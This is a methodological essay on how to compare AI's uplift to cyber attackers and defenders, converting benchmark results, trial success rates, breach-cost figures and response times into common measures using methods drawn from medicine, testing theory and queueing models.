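To find the expensive steps, ten security experts at Google estimated the work behind 13 historical attacks, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds. The estimates assume that a Google security expert of median skill repeats each attack without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. In nine of the attacks, preparing the tools was a bottleneck, meaning it took at least 10% of the total effort. It cost $206,700 on average in those nine, or about 100 working days.

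These dollar figures are labour multiplied by an assumed salary. The labour cost would be a tenth as high for a criminal willing to work for $50,000 a year. The averages also depend heavily on which attacks are included. The final step, in which attackers steal or destroy what they came for, cost $525,000 on average across five attacks, but $16,500 without SolarWinds. That implies about $2.6 million for SolarWinds.

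Money can also measure defence, because defenders can make successful attacks more expensive. If an attempt costs $1,000 and 2% succeed, each success costs the attacker $50,000 on average. A defence that halves the success rate raises this to $100,000.

It is also unclear how much a lower cost increases harm. If AI halves the cost of an attempt, a gang with a fixed budget could make twice as many attempts, whereas a gang that can only negotiate so many ransoms at once might not make any more. The framework doesn't measure this response or estimate AI's effect in dollars. The paper reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, by now an old model, solved 11 of 50 challenges, and rates the potential cost reductions on a colour scale. For now, the framework is more useful for choosing which steps to defend than for calculating net risk.

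### Why a bug bounty does not measure loss

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring both attack and defence in dollars. Many organisations pay outsiders a reward, called a bug bounty, for reporting flaws in their software. The benchmark contains 40 real flaws from 25 software projects, with bounties from $10 to $30,485. Eight AI agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: finding a flaw and writing a working attack on it, exploiting a flaw from a description, and patching it.

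The agent that earned the most from patching fixed 90% of the flaws, worth $14,422 in bounties. The agent that was best at finding flaws found 12.5%, worth $3,720. The paper gives totals of $69,508 for patching and $9,700 for finding, but these add up the earnings of all eight agents, which often solved the same tasks. Counting each bounty once gives $14,793.50 for patching and $5,825 for finding.

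Finding a flaw helps whichever side finds it, and exploiting a known flaw, the task most specific to attackers, has no dollar value. One agent exploited 67.5% of the flaws, which added nothing to either total. The totals therefore don't show that defence was ahead by about $9,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their dollar figures don't account for the harm from such attacks, which is harder to quantify.

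Even when a task has a price, that price is the bounty an organisation pays for a finding. It depends on the organisation's budget and what researchers will accept, not on whether a criminal would ever have used the flaw. The benchmark includes flaws in curl and Django, free software that many other systems rely on. An attack through either could cost those systems' owners far more than the project could pay as a bounty.

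The bounty for a fix is also only about a quarter of the bounty for a report. For three of the flaws, this is because the Internet Bug Bounty programme gives 80% of each award to the person who reports the flaw and 20% to the project that fixes it. The ratio doesn't reflect how much harm each prevents, since a report prevents none unless someone acts on it.

### IBM's breach figures

A reader looking for a ready-made conversion would probably find IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026*. It puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, and finds that organisations with extensive AI and automation in their security had costs $1.93 million lower than those with none. IBM's press release, *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), puts the average cost of breaches in which attackers used AI at $6 million, about $1 million above the overall average. *AI‑powered adversaries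 and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), also from IBM, presents the two differences together and calls the savings a "defensive counterweight". Subtracting the $1 million increase from the $1.93 million saving suggests that AI makes the average breach $930,000 cheaper.

However, all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a breach, so the figures measure what a breach costs. They don't measure how AI changes the number of breaches. Suppose there are 100 breaches a year at $4.99 million each, for a total of $499 million. If AI made each one $930,000 cheaper but doubled their number, the total would rise to $812 million. The figures could also understate the benefit of defensive AI, since the study leaves out every attack that it stopped completely.

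The two differences also have different baselines. IBM compares breaches involving attackers' AI with the average breach, but compares extensive users of defensive AI with organisations that use none. The average breach is a poor baseline for AI-enabled attacks, because human error or IT failures caused 45% of breaches (Underhill, 2026, *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*). Attackers also used AI most against financial services and energy companies, and breaches in financial services cost $6.3 million on average, so some of the extra $1 million may reflect the choice of victim.

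The $1.93 million difference has a similar problem. Companies that use a lot of security AI may also have larger security teams, better backups or less sensitive data. The average breach cost $4.99 million and lasted 247 days, or about $20,000 a day. These companies identified and contained breaches 65 days faster, which at that rate would explain only about $1.3 million of the difference, so the other $600,000 or so would have to come from something else.

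IBM itself gives a higher rate of $1,100 an hour. It seems to have divided the cost by only the 183 days that organisations took to identify a breach, leaving out the 64 days they took to contain it. Even at that rate, 65 days would be worth only $1.7 million. Both calculations probably overstate AI's benefit, because they assume that every cost grows with time, while some, such as the cost of telling customers about the breach, mostly don't.

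Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) attributes this $1.33 million gap almost entirely to speed, but severe breaches may take longer to deal with. The previous year's figures also give reason for doubt. Enterprise Security Tech reported savings of $1.9 million and 80 days from that edition, so the time saved has since fallen by almost a fifth while the money saved has not fallen. A 12% rise in the average cost of a breach explains only part of this difference.

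IBM sells security software, and an older edition of the report describes its sample as "non-scientific". The report can still suggest a loss per successful attack for organisations like those in the sample, but it cannot be used to estimate harm enabled or harm averted.

### How medicine weighs benefits against harms

Doctors often have to compare unlike effects, such as strokes prevented and bleeding caused. One common approach is to express both as numbers of patients. The *number needed to treat* is how many people must take a treatment for one to benefit, and the *number needed to harm* is how many must take it for one to be harmed. Puhan, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for organizing and selecting quantitative approaches for benefit-harm assessment*, give the example of warfarin, which prevents about 31 strokes a year per 1,000 patients with an irregular heartbeat, so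 the number needed to treat is 32.

The same calculation works for security trials. RAND's 18-point gain means one extra completed attack chain for every five or six novices with AI. In the phishing trial, a perfect agent's verdicts led to one extra catch for every 11 malicious emails. Both results are now counts of events, but a completed attack chain is not equivalent to a caught email. Puhan and colleagues suggest that researchers seldom divide one number by the other because doing so would give the benefit and the harm equal weight.

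Some methods state their weights explicitly. To assess tamoxifen, a drug that prevents breast cancer but can cause strokes and other cancers, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute gave life-threatening events a weight of 1, severe events 0.5 and other events 0. For a 45-year-old woman with a uterus and a 4% risk of invasive breast cancer over five years, they calculated that the drug would prevent a net 196 events per 10,000 women. For Black women in their fifties with the same cancer risk, it would do more harm than good. Net risk from AI could likewise be positive in one population and negative in another, even if the uplift were the same.

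*Decision curve analysis*, a method for judging medical tests, makes the exchange rate part of the formula:

**net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × exchange rate**

Here *n* is the number of patients, and the exchange rate is the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and so needs an exchange rate to work out the profit.

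In their example, 10% of men with a suspicious blood test have a dangerous prostate cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Per 100 men, it finds four cancers and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies. Suppose a doctor would do a biopsy only if the risk of cancer were above 10% (odds of 1 to 9). This doctor treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, so the exchange rate is 1/9 and the net benefit is 4 − 9 × 1/9, or three cancers per 100 men. A biopsy for everyone would find all ten cancers but lead to 90 unnecessary biopsies, for a net benefit of zero. The better choice depends on the exchange rate. If a missed cancer were 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy for everyone would have a net benefit of 8.2, compared with 3.8 for the test.

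The four-to-one scoring of malicious and harmless emails in Bono's phishing trial sets such a rate. Under this scoring, an analyst should call an email malicious if it has a more than 20% chance of being malicious. In the earlier example of 1,000 reported emails, analysts catch 93 malicious ones without the agent and 83 with it, but their false alarms fall from about 310 to about 13. At four to one, the net benefit is about 16 malicious emails without the agent and 80 with it. Leaving aside the time the agent saves, analysts do better without it if a missed malicious email is more than about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems quite possible when a missed email can lead to a breach costing millions.

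These weights are usually a matter of judgement. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that the underlying gains and losses are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues therefore calculate net benefit over a range of reasonable exchange rates and look for the option that does best across that range. Analysts converting the results of security trials can do the same.

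But medicine's methods solve only part of the problem. A warfarin trial counts actual strokes, so researchers only have to judge how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed. The security trials count minutes and captured flags, so converting their results also requires evidence of how many attacks an hour of analysts' time prevents, which value judgements can't provide.

### Who bears the loss, and rare catastrophes

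A total in any unit doesn't show who gains and who loses. If defensive AI saves large companies $50 million while attackers' AI costs small companies $40 million, net risk is minus $10 million, but the small companies are worse off. Cyentia found that the yearly chance of an incident had more than doubled for companies with under $1 billion in revenue and halved for those with over $100 billion, a difference that an average across all companies would not have shown. Most of that change came before today's AI, so it isn't evidence of AI's effects.

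The total also depends on whose losses count. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that companies may overestimate the damage from an attack, because some of the revenue they lose goes to competitors. If a bank's customers move to another bank after a breach, the first bank loses money but the country may lose very little. Harm to suppliers and customers, however, may not appear in the victim's accounts. A company and a government could therefore calculate different totals for the same attacks.

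An expected loss gives no extra weight to catastrophes, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million. Many people would pay more to avoid the first, because a society can absorb many small losses more easily than one enormous one. An analyst can report the chance of a loss above some very high level alongside the expected loss, but how much extra weight to give that chance is a value judgement.

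For the worst biological attacks, even the expected loss is mostly guesswork. Suppose AI saves $200 million a year by preventing ordinary cybercrime, but also adds a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people. The added risk averages 100 deaths a year, or $1 billion at $10 million per death, which is more than the savings. If the added chance is instead one in a million, the average is ten deaths, or $100 million, which is less than the savings. A trial with 150 participants is too small to show which of these probabilities is right.

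## Putting speed and success on one scale, and adjusting for task difficulty

Time savings and success rates both depend on how long people need to complete a task and when the trial ends. Analysts who sort reported emails nearly always reach a verdict on each one, so apart from accuracy, a trial can only detect a difference in how long they take. Most novices cannot finish an attack chain in eight hours, so researchers count the ones who do. If the analysts had only ten minutes for the whole queue, most of them would fail, and the researchers would report a completion rate. If the novices had a year, the researchers might be able to report average times.

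### Converting success rates into speed

The simplest conversion assumes a constant completion rate, meaning that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour as in any other hour. If that chance is 10%, then 90% of people are still working after one hour, 81% after two and 43% after eight, so 57% finish within an eight-hour limit. When time runs continuously instead of in whole hours, the share who finish is:

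**p = 1 − exp(−rate × time limit)**

Solving this for the rate gives −ln(1 − p) divided by the time limit, where ln is the natural logarithm. If both groups have the same limit, it cancels out when we divide one rate by the other:

**rate ratio = ln(1 − p1) ÷ ln(1 − p0)**

Here p1 is the success rate with AI and p0 the success rate without it. The *rate ratio* is the number of task completions per unit of time in the group with AI, divided by the same number in the group without it.

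RAND's summary gives no baseline for its 18-point gain, so the baselines here are illustrative. A rise from 20% to 38% gives a rate ratio of 2.1 (ln(0.62) ÷ ln(0.80)), while an equal rise from 60% to 78% gives only 1.7. The conversion is easier for defenders. Analysts who need 30% less time per alert get through 1.4 times as many alerts per hour (1 ÷ 0.7).

The same method works for the trials with published baselines. The intervals below are rough, and those for RAND assume 39 novices in each group.

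| Trial | Result | Rate ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bono, whole queue of emails | 11% less time | 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Bono, Grana and Xu, live incidents | 30% less time | 1.4 | 1.0 to between 2.0 and 2.5 |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 55% to 69% succeed | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks | 6.6% to 5.2% succeed | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
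| Aguirre and colleagues, if the baseline is 20% | 20% to 38% succeed | 2.1 | 0.9 to 5.1 |
| Aguirre and colleagues, if the baseline is 60% | 60% to 78% succeed | 1.7 | 0.9 to 2.9 |

All of these intervals overlap, so the trials cannot show whether AI speeds up attackers more than defenders.

### Where the conversion fails

A constant rate describes a long attack poorly. Nobody completes a whole chain in the first ten minutes, and people probably become more likely to finish as they learn about the target. Suppose the completion rate rises in proportion to the time already spent. Then −ln(1 − p) grows with the square of time, so the speedup is the square root of 2.1. The rise from 20% to 38% then means that novices with AI work about 1.5 times as fast, almost the same as the 1.4 for defenders. So the attackers' apparent lead in speed can come entirely from the assumption of a constant rate.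 Researchers could test that assumption with individual finishing times, as long as they also include the people who ran out of time, but not with completion rates at a single deadline.

The formula also assumes that everyone would succeed eventually. With 80 hours instead of eight, it predicts that 89% of the novices would finish without AI and 99% with it, so the gap would shrink from 18 points to 10. But perhaps 20% of the novices already had the necessary skills, AI gave those skills to another 18%, and nobody else would ever finish. The gap would then stay at 18 points however long they worked, and AI would not have made anyone faster. Real attackers have no eight-hour limit, so it matters a lot whether AI saves time for people who would have succeeded anyway or lets people succeed who would otherwise have failed.

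There is some evidence that extra time doesn't always help. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), professional penetration testers each found between 3 and 13 valid flaws. The time they spent active, measured from their typing, did not correlate with their success. Some of the AI agents in the study declared themselves finished early, one in under 20 minutes, so a longer limit would not have helped them either. These results are a reason not to treat speed and success as interchangeable, but they don't show that an extra hour is useless to a given person, because more skilled people may simply need less time.

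The formula gives no answer when everyone fails or everyone succeeds. Both problems occur in AISI's Zero Energy test, the simulated network with stronger security. GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs, so they have identical success rates. But Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median solution took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model was therefore about 2.8 times as fast. GPT-5.6 Sol has no solution time to compare, and dividing by its success rate of zero would make any improvement look infinite.

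A small trial with zero successes can also miss a large effect. If none of 39 people complete a task, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. AI could therefore raise the rate from 1% to 7%, a rate ratio of about seven, and a trial of RAND's size might record no successes in either group. For the harder chains in that trial, "no measurable difference" is a better description than "no uplift".

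Comparing only the people who finish can miss most of the gain from AI, because it leaves out everyone who needed more time than the test allowed. If the rate is constant and AI raises the share who succeed within eight hours from 20% to 38%, the rate doubles, but finishers' average time falls only about 5%, from 3.9 hours to 3.7. RAND's figure of 2.2 for novices who completed a challenge therefore does not confirm the 2.1 above, although the numbers are similar. If the 2.2 is real, it is evidence against a constant rate.

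Speed is also worth less if accuracy falls. Suppose AI cuts the time per alert by 30%, but analysts get 80% of their verdicts right instead of 90%. They reach 1.27 times as many correct verdicts per hour, compared with 1.43 times if accuracy had stayed the same. Even the lower figure overstates the benefit, because it counts a wrong verdict only as wasted time. An attacker who submits the wrong flag finds out immediately and can try again, but an analyst who closes a malicious alert as harmless may not find out until the attack has caused damage.

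### Floors, ceilings and the difficulty curve

A trial can show little about differences in ability when a task is so hard that almost everyone fails (a *floor effect*) or so easy that almost everyone succeeds (a *ceiling effect*). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives an example of a ceiling effect from tests of AI models without human participants. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5, so those benchmarks could hide how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

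*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, corrects for this by estimating people's ability and the difficulty of tasks together. A student who gets a hard question right has shown more ability than one who gets an easy question right. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, apply a common version of the theory to AI models:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))**

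If a participant's ability equals the task's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. The number *a* measures how sharply a task separates strong from weak participants. If *a* is zero, ability makes no difference to the result.

If *a* is 1 and AI adds one unit of ability, people's success rate rises from 50% to 73% on a task of medium difficulty, from 2% to 5% on a hard one, and from 98% to 99% on an easy one. The same added ability produces gains of 23, 3 and 1 percentage points, but it multiplies the odds of success by 2.7 in each case.

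This makes it harder to interpret RAND's results by skill level. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices, 18 points compared with 5 for technical participants, may be a sign of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps less skilled people most. But if novices rose from 20% to 38% and technical participants from 90% to 95%, their gains in ability would be similar, at 0.9 and 0.7 units. If technical participants instead rose from 50% to 55%, they would have gained only 0.2 units, and AI would have helped novices more. We can't tell which happened without the baselines.

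The difficulty curve and the constant-rate formula can also disagree. A rise from 20% to 38% multiplies the odds by 2.5, and a rise from 60% to 78% multiplies them by 2.4, so the two gains are nearly equal on the curve. The constant-rate formula gives ratios of 2.1 and 1.7, so the second gain is clearly smaller by that measure. Each method is valid under its own assumptions about how people succeed. The difficulty curve seems more natural for a puzzle that people either can or can't solve, and the rate formula for work that mainly takes time. The two methods nearly agree when success is rare. For a rise from 1% to 2%, both give a ratio of about 2, which is the ratio of the success rates.

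An analyst who finds that AI adds 0.9 units on an easy attack chain could use the curve to estimate its effect on a harder one from the difference in difficulty. This works only if AI adds about the same ability at every level of difficulty. Checking that requires results from people with and without AI on tasks of several difficulties.

### Hack The Box's comparison at four difficulty levels

The closest thing to such a dataset comes from Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, covers a 72-hour capture-the-flag competition held in November 2025. It compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not use AI. All the teams had the same 36 challenges, which ranged from Very Easy to Hard.

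From Very Easy to Easy challenges, the advantage of teams with AI shrinks in percentage points but grows as a ratio. The average solve rate on Very Easy challenges was 42.6% for teams with AI and 19.1% for teams without it, compared with 20.1% and 5.9% on Easy challenges. The gain therefore falls from 23.5 to 14.2 percentage points, while the hazard ratio implied by these solve rates rises from 2.6 to 3.7 and the odds ratio rises from 3.1 to 4.0.

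Hack The Box reports that the solve-rate advantage of teams with AI over human teams rises from 2.40 times on Very Easy challenges to 3.89 times on Medium ones, then falls to 2.97 times on Hard ones. The company interprets the fall as a limit to what AI can do. But part of the rise would happen even if AI helped equally at every level. If AI always multiplied the odds of solving a challenge by 3.1, teams with AI would solve 2.2 times as many challenges where the human solve rate is 19.1%, and 2.8 times as many where it is 5.9%. The ratio would approach 3.1 where almost no human team succeeds. A constant benefit would therefore produce roughly the 2.97 reported for Hard challenges, but not the 3.89 for Medium ones.

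These ratios are also less stable than they look. Hack The Box calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages them, so its figure for Very Easy challenges is 2.40 rather than the 2.23 you get by dividing 42.6% by 19.1%. A challenge that hardly anyone solves can therefore have a large effect on the average. If two human teams and two AI teams solve it, its ratio is 8, and one more AI team raises that to 12. The three challenges that no AI team solved are better evidence of some kind of limit, but that was a limit of the agents available in November 2025.

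The AI teams' overall advantage over human-only teams is 3.2-fold among all active teams, but 1.7-fold (27% against 16%) among teams that solved at least one challenge. The second comparison excludes more than half of the human-only teams but only about a quarter of the AI teams, so it leaves out part of the benefit it is supposed to measure.

AI teams' advantages in speed and success also change in opposite directions among the strongest teams. In the top 5%, their advantage in solve rate shrinks to 1.69 times, while their advantage in speed grows to 4.1 times, from 1.4 times among all teams that solved a given challenge. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) adds that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than similar teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box describes the best AI teams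 as "Much Faster, Not Much More Capable", which may be right, but ceiling effects would produce the same pattern. A team that already solves 60% of the challenges cannot double its solve rate, but it can still become four times as fast. The figures for the top 5% may also come from only about six AI teams.

The biggest weakness is that teams chose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports on a later Hack The Box competition, in which 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, although agents held only 2.7% of the registered accounts. If strong teams are more likely to adopt AI, some of the 3.2-times advantage comes from skill they already had. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in persuading security managers that their staff need AI training. I would therefore use the results as a rough guide to how AI's effect varies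 with difficulty, but not use the 3.2 figure as an estimate of uplift.

Across the skills in the same competition, the advantage of AI teams was smallest in forensics, the work of reconstructing an attack from the traces it left, at 1.68 times, and largest in secure coding, at 5.15 times. Both skills matter to defenders, so even within defence the benefit of AI varies about threefold with the type of task.

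Differences in speed can vary far more with task difficulty. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026), by the developers of an AI hacking tool called CAI, reports that CAI was 799 times faster than human competitors on very easy challenges but close to human speed on the hardest. An analyst who applied the result from very easy challenges to a difficult attack could overstate CAI's speed advantage by a factor of several hundred.

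### Measuring difficulty in human time

An analyst can place an alert and an attack chain on one difficulty scale by using the time each would take a skilled person. METR, a research non-profit, uses this measure to define an AI model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Researchers time people on many tasks, or ask experts to estimate the times, and run the model on the same tasks. They then fit a curve of the model's success rate against task length and find where it crosses 50%.

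Liu and colleagues found good support for using time in this way. They estimated the difficulty of METR's 170 tasks using only which AI models solved them, then compared the estimates with human completion times. Estimated difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time, which explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty meant that a task took people about 2.3 times as long. But most of those tasks involve software and AI research, and a task that is hard for AI is not always hard for people.

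Horizons for offensive cyber tasks have grown quickly. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) reports finding in June 2025 that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes, doubling about every five months. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested ten security professionals. It put the horizon at about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two studies used different tasks and gave the models different amounts of compute, so progress explains only part of the thirtyfold difference.

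The UK institute uses a stricter standard of 80% success. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from an estimate of eight months in November 2025. At that pace, horizons would grow roughly tenfold between August 2025, the date of the models in RAND's human trial, and December 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already exceeded the trend.

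By then, AISI was running out of tasks that could measure the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI could estimate a horizon only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate one. As with the eight-hour limit for people, the choice of token limit partly decides whether a test finds differences in success. Harder tests may not solve this for long. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive as saying that the institute had expected it to last much longer.

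Time horizons are useful for judging which attacks AI can now carry out and how out of date an older trial is. They don't measure uplift, because they describe an AI working alone.

### The same performance scale can still mean different harm

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of scale can change a conclusion. It compares the best AI models with cheaper ones, plotting the same trend in progress on two scales. The gap between them keeps growing when measured in time horizons, but eventually closes when measured by success on tasks of a fixed length, because no model can score above 100%.

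In a simple version of their argument, a task is a series of independent steps, each with the same small chance of error. If that chance is 1%, a model completes a 69-step task about half the time. If it is halved to 0.5%, the model completes a task twice as long, about 138 steps, at the same rate. This improvement raises the success rate from 90% to 95% on a ten-step task, and from 50% to 71% on a 69-step task. If defenders' tasks are short and attackers' tasks are long, the same improvement in AI will look much larger for attackers when researchers count successes.

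The right measure depends on the harm. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harm may occur once a model can reliably perform a particular task, such as reproducing a known software flaw, so further improvement adds little to it. Other harm can keep growing as attackers reach more targets or exploit flaws faster. They also note that offence and defence need not lie on the same performance scale. One model might be better at finding flaws and another at detecting intrusions, and the outcome depends on how those abilities interact.

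Even a perfectly measured rate ratio doesn't determine how much the harm changes. Suppose AI makes attackers twice as fast. If they would otherwise succeed 1% of the time before giving up, they now succeed about 2% of the time, which doubles the number of successful attacks. If they would otherwise succeed 95% of the time, the number rises by only 5%. Similarly, doubling defenders' speed may prevent a great deal of harm if they had been responding just too late, but no additional harm if they were already responding in time.

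## Estimating the harm averted by time saved

A minute saved on an alert prevents harm only if the organisation spends it on security and the task takes up enough of the response for the saving to matter. The saving must also shorten the wait before someone acts, and the response must come in time to stop the attacker. Most of these conditions reduce the benefit, but a long queue of alerts can multiply it.

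### Whether saved time becomes security work

*Pass-through* is the share of saved time that goes into extra or earlier security work. If AI saves a team of ten analysts 30% of their time, it frees the equivalent of three analysts. The employer can keep all ten, who will then get to alerts sooner and look at more of them, or it can lay off three. Seven analysts with AI have the same capacity as ten without it, so alerts wait about as long as before, though each one takes less time once an analyst opens it. None of the defender trials recorded what analysts did with the time they saved, so anyone converting the results has to assume a figure for pass-through.

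Software development has better data. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week a year earlier. The full set of tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. The gains may shrink further after release. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace.

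Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, where zero would mean that more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other at all. In a simplified process with one AI stage and one human stage of equal weight, that elasticity gives:

**output = (½ × AI stage⁻³ + ½ × human stage⁻³)^(−1/3)**

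Both stages start with a productivity of 1. If the AI stage's productivity rises to 2.8, a gain of 180%, output rises by 24%. If it becomes infinite, output still rises by only 26%.

Security work has similar stages. After an analyst decides that an alert is real, someone may have to approve disconnecting a server, and someone else has to clean and restore it. Much of the time saved on alerts therefore plausibly doesn't shorten the whole process. But the ratio of 30% to 180%, about one-sixth, is not an estimate of pass-through in security, because it compares amounts of output rather than hours and includes the effect of later bottlenecks. The developers also chose whether to adopt AI, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not carry over to other fields.

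### How much of the response gets faster

Suppose a team contains an intruder an hour after entry, on average, and spends 12 minutes of that hour (20%) reviewing the alert. If AI cuts the review time by 30%, it saves 3.6 minutes, or 6% of the hour. Even an AI that reviewed alerts instantly would save only 20%.

The rest of the hour may include waiting for a tool to raise the alert, gathering evidence and getting permission to act. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), based on more than 750 major incidents, found that the evidence of an attack was often in the victim's logs, but teams had to piece it together from several disconnected sources. An AI that pieced evidence together well would speed up more of the response than one that only summarises alerts.

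The timing of the saved hours matters too. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases the security company handled, found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours. An hour that an analyst saves on Tuesday afternoon doesn't help whoever is on call at two the next morning. For a company with nobody watching at night, an AI that can isolate a machine by itself could prevent much more harm than its effect on daytime handling times suggests.

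### Whether the queue gets shorter

Suppose one analyst can handle 10 alerts an hour, or one every six minutes on average. Alerts arrive at random, handling times also vary, and the analyst takes alerts in the order they arrive. The average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review, in hours, is then:

**total time = 1 ÷ (alerts handled per hour − alerts arriving per hour)**

If 9 alerts arrive each hour, the total time is an hour, including 54 minutes of waiting. A 30% cut in handling time raises the analyst's capacity to 14.3 alerts an hour and reduces the total time to 11 minutes. If only 2 alerts arrive each hour, the same cut reduces the total time from 7.5 minutes to 5. The response therefore comes 49 minutes sooner at 9 alerts an hour, but less than three minutes sooner at 2. A trial that gives people a fixed set of alerts cannot measure this difference, because no alerts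 wait in a queue.

The large effect disappears if the employer cuts staff until capacity is back at 10 alerts an hour. It also shrinks for the most dangerous alerts if the team already handles them first. If one of the nine alerts each hour is urgent and the analyst drops everything else for it, AI cuts the total time for urgent alerts from 6.7 minutes to 4.5, and for the others, which looked less important, from 67 minutes to 12.

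But some of those alerts are the start of serious attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Often one criminal group breaks in and then hands the access to another, which does the damage. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Kutscher therefore advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. A shorter queue for ordinary alerts would help them do so.

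AI can also add alerts to the queue. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported in its August *Threat Hunting Report* that leads triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by people. Without the number of each kind, we can't tell how much the total grew. But if arrivals rose by the same proportion as capacity, from 9 to 12.9 an hour, the total time with AI would be 42 minutes instead of 11. With 14 arrivals an hour, it would be three and a half hours.

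The tool could avert a lot of harm even though waits are longer and the analyst is hardly better off than before AI. Without it, an analyst facing 12.9 alerts an hour could handle only 10, and the backlog would grow until the team started ignoring alerts.

### Whether the response beats the attacker

An earlier response prevents most harm when it changes who wins the race between defender and attacker. If the team contains intruders at a constant rate, the earlier formula for finishing within a time limit becomes:

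**chance of containment = 1 − exp(−attacker's time ÷ average response time)**

Cutting the average response time from 60 to 42 minutes raises the chance of containment from 39% to 51% if the attacker needs 30 minutes. If the attacker needs five minutes, the chance rises from 8% to 11%. If the attacker needs ten hours, it hardly rises, because the team was almost certain to contain the attack anyway. The gain peaks at 13 percentage points, for attackers who need about 50 minutes.

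The cut from 60 to 42 minutes assumes that the whole response becomes 30% faster. If AI speeds up only the 12-minute review by 30%, the average response takes 56.4 minutes, and the chance of stopping a 30-minute attacker rises by two percentage points instead of twelve. For 100 intrusions a year that each cost $50,000 unless the team contains them in time, the harm averted is about $600,000 if the whole response is faster and $100,000 if only the review is. Both figures are consistent with a trial in which AI cut the time for a task by 30%.

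The estimate also depends on how much response times are assumed to vary. If every response took exactly 60 minutes without AI and 42 with it, an attacker who needs 30 minutes would always win in both cases, and one who needs 50 minutes would go from always winning to always losing. The conversion therefore requires an estimate of how often responses are much faster or slower than average, as well as the average time saved.

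Attackers' speeds vary widely. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) measured "breakout time", which is how long intruders take to move from the first machine they enter to another. The average for criminal groups in 2025 was 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds. In the fastest cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated, attackers went from entry to data theft in 72 minutes. The attackers in Sophos's cases took a median of 3.4 hours to target Active Directory, the Microsoft system that controls accounts and permissions on many company networks, and typically stole data about 79 hours after the attack began.

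The table applies the formula to these times.

| Attacker's step | Time after entry | Contained in time, 60-minute response | Contained in time, 42-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread to another machine, fastest (CrowdStrike) | 27 seconds | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Spread to another machine, average (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes | 38% | 50% |
| Data theft, fastest cases (Palo Alto Networks) | 72 minutes | 70% | 82% |
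| Attempt on Active Directory, median (Sophos) | 3.4 hours | 97% | 99% |
| Data theft, typical (Sophos) | 79 hours | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

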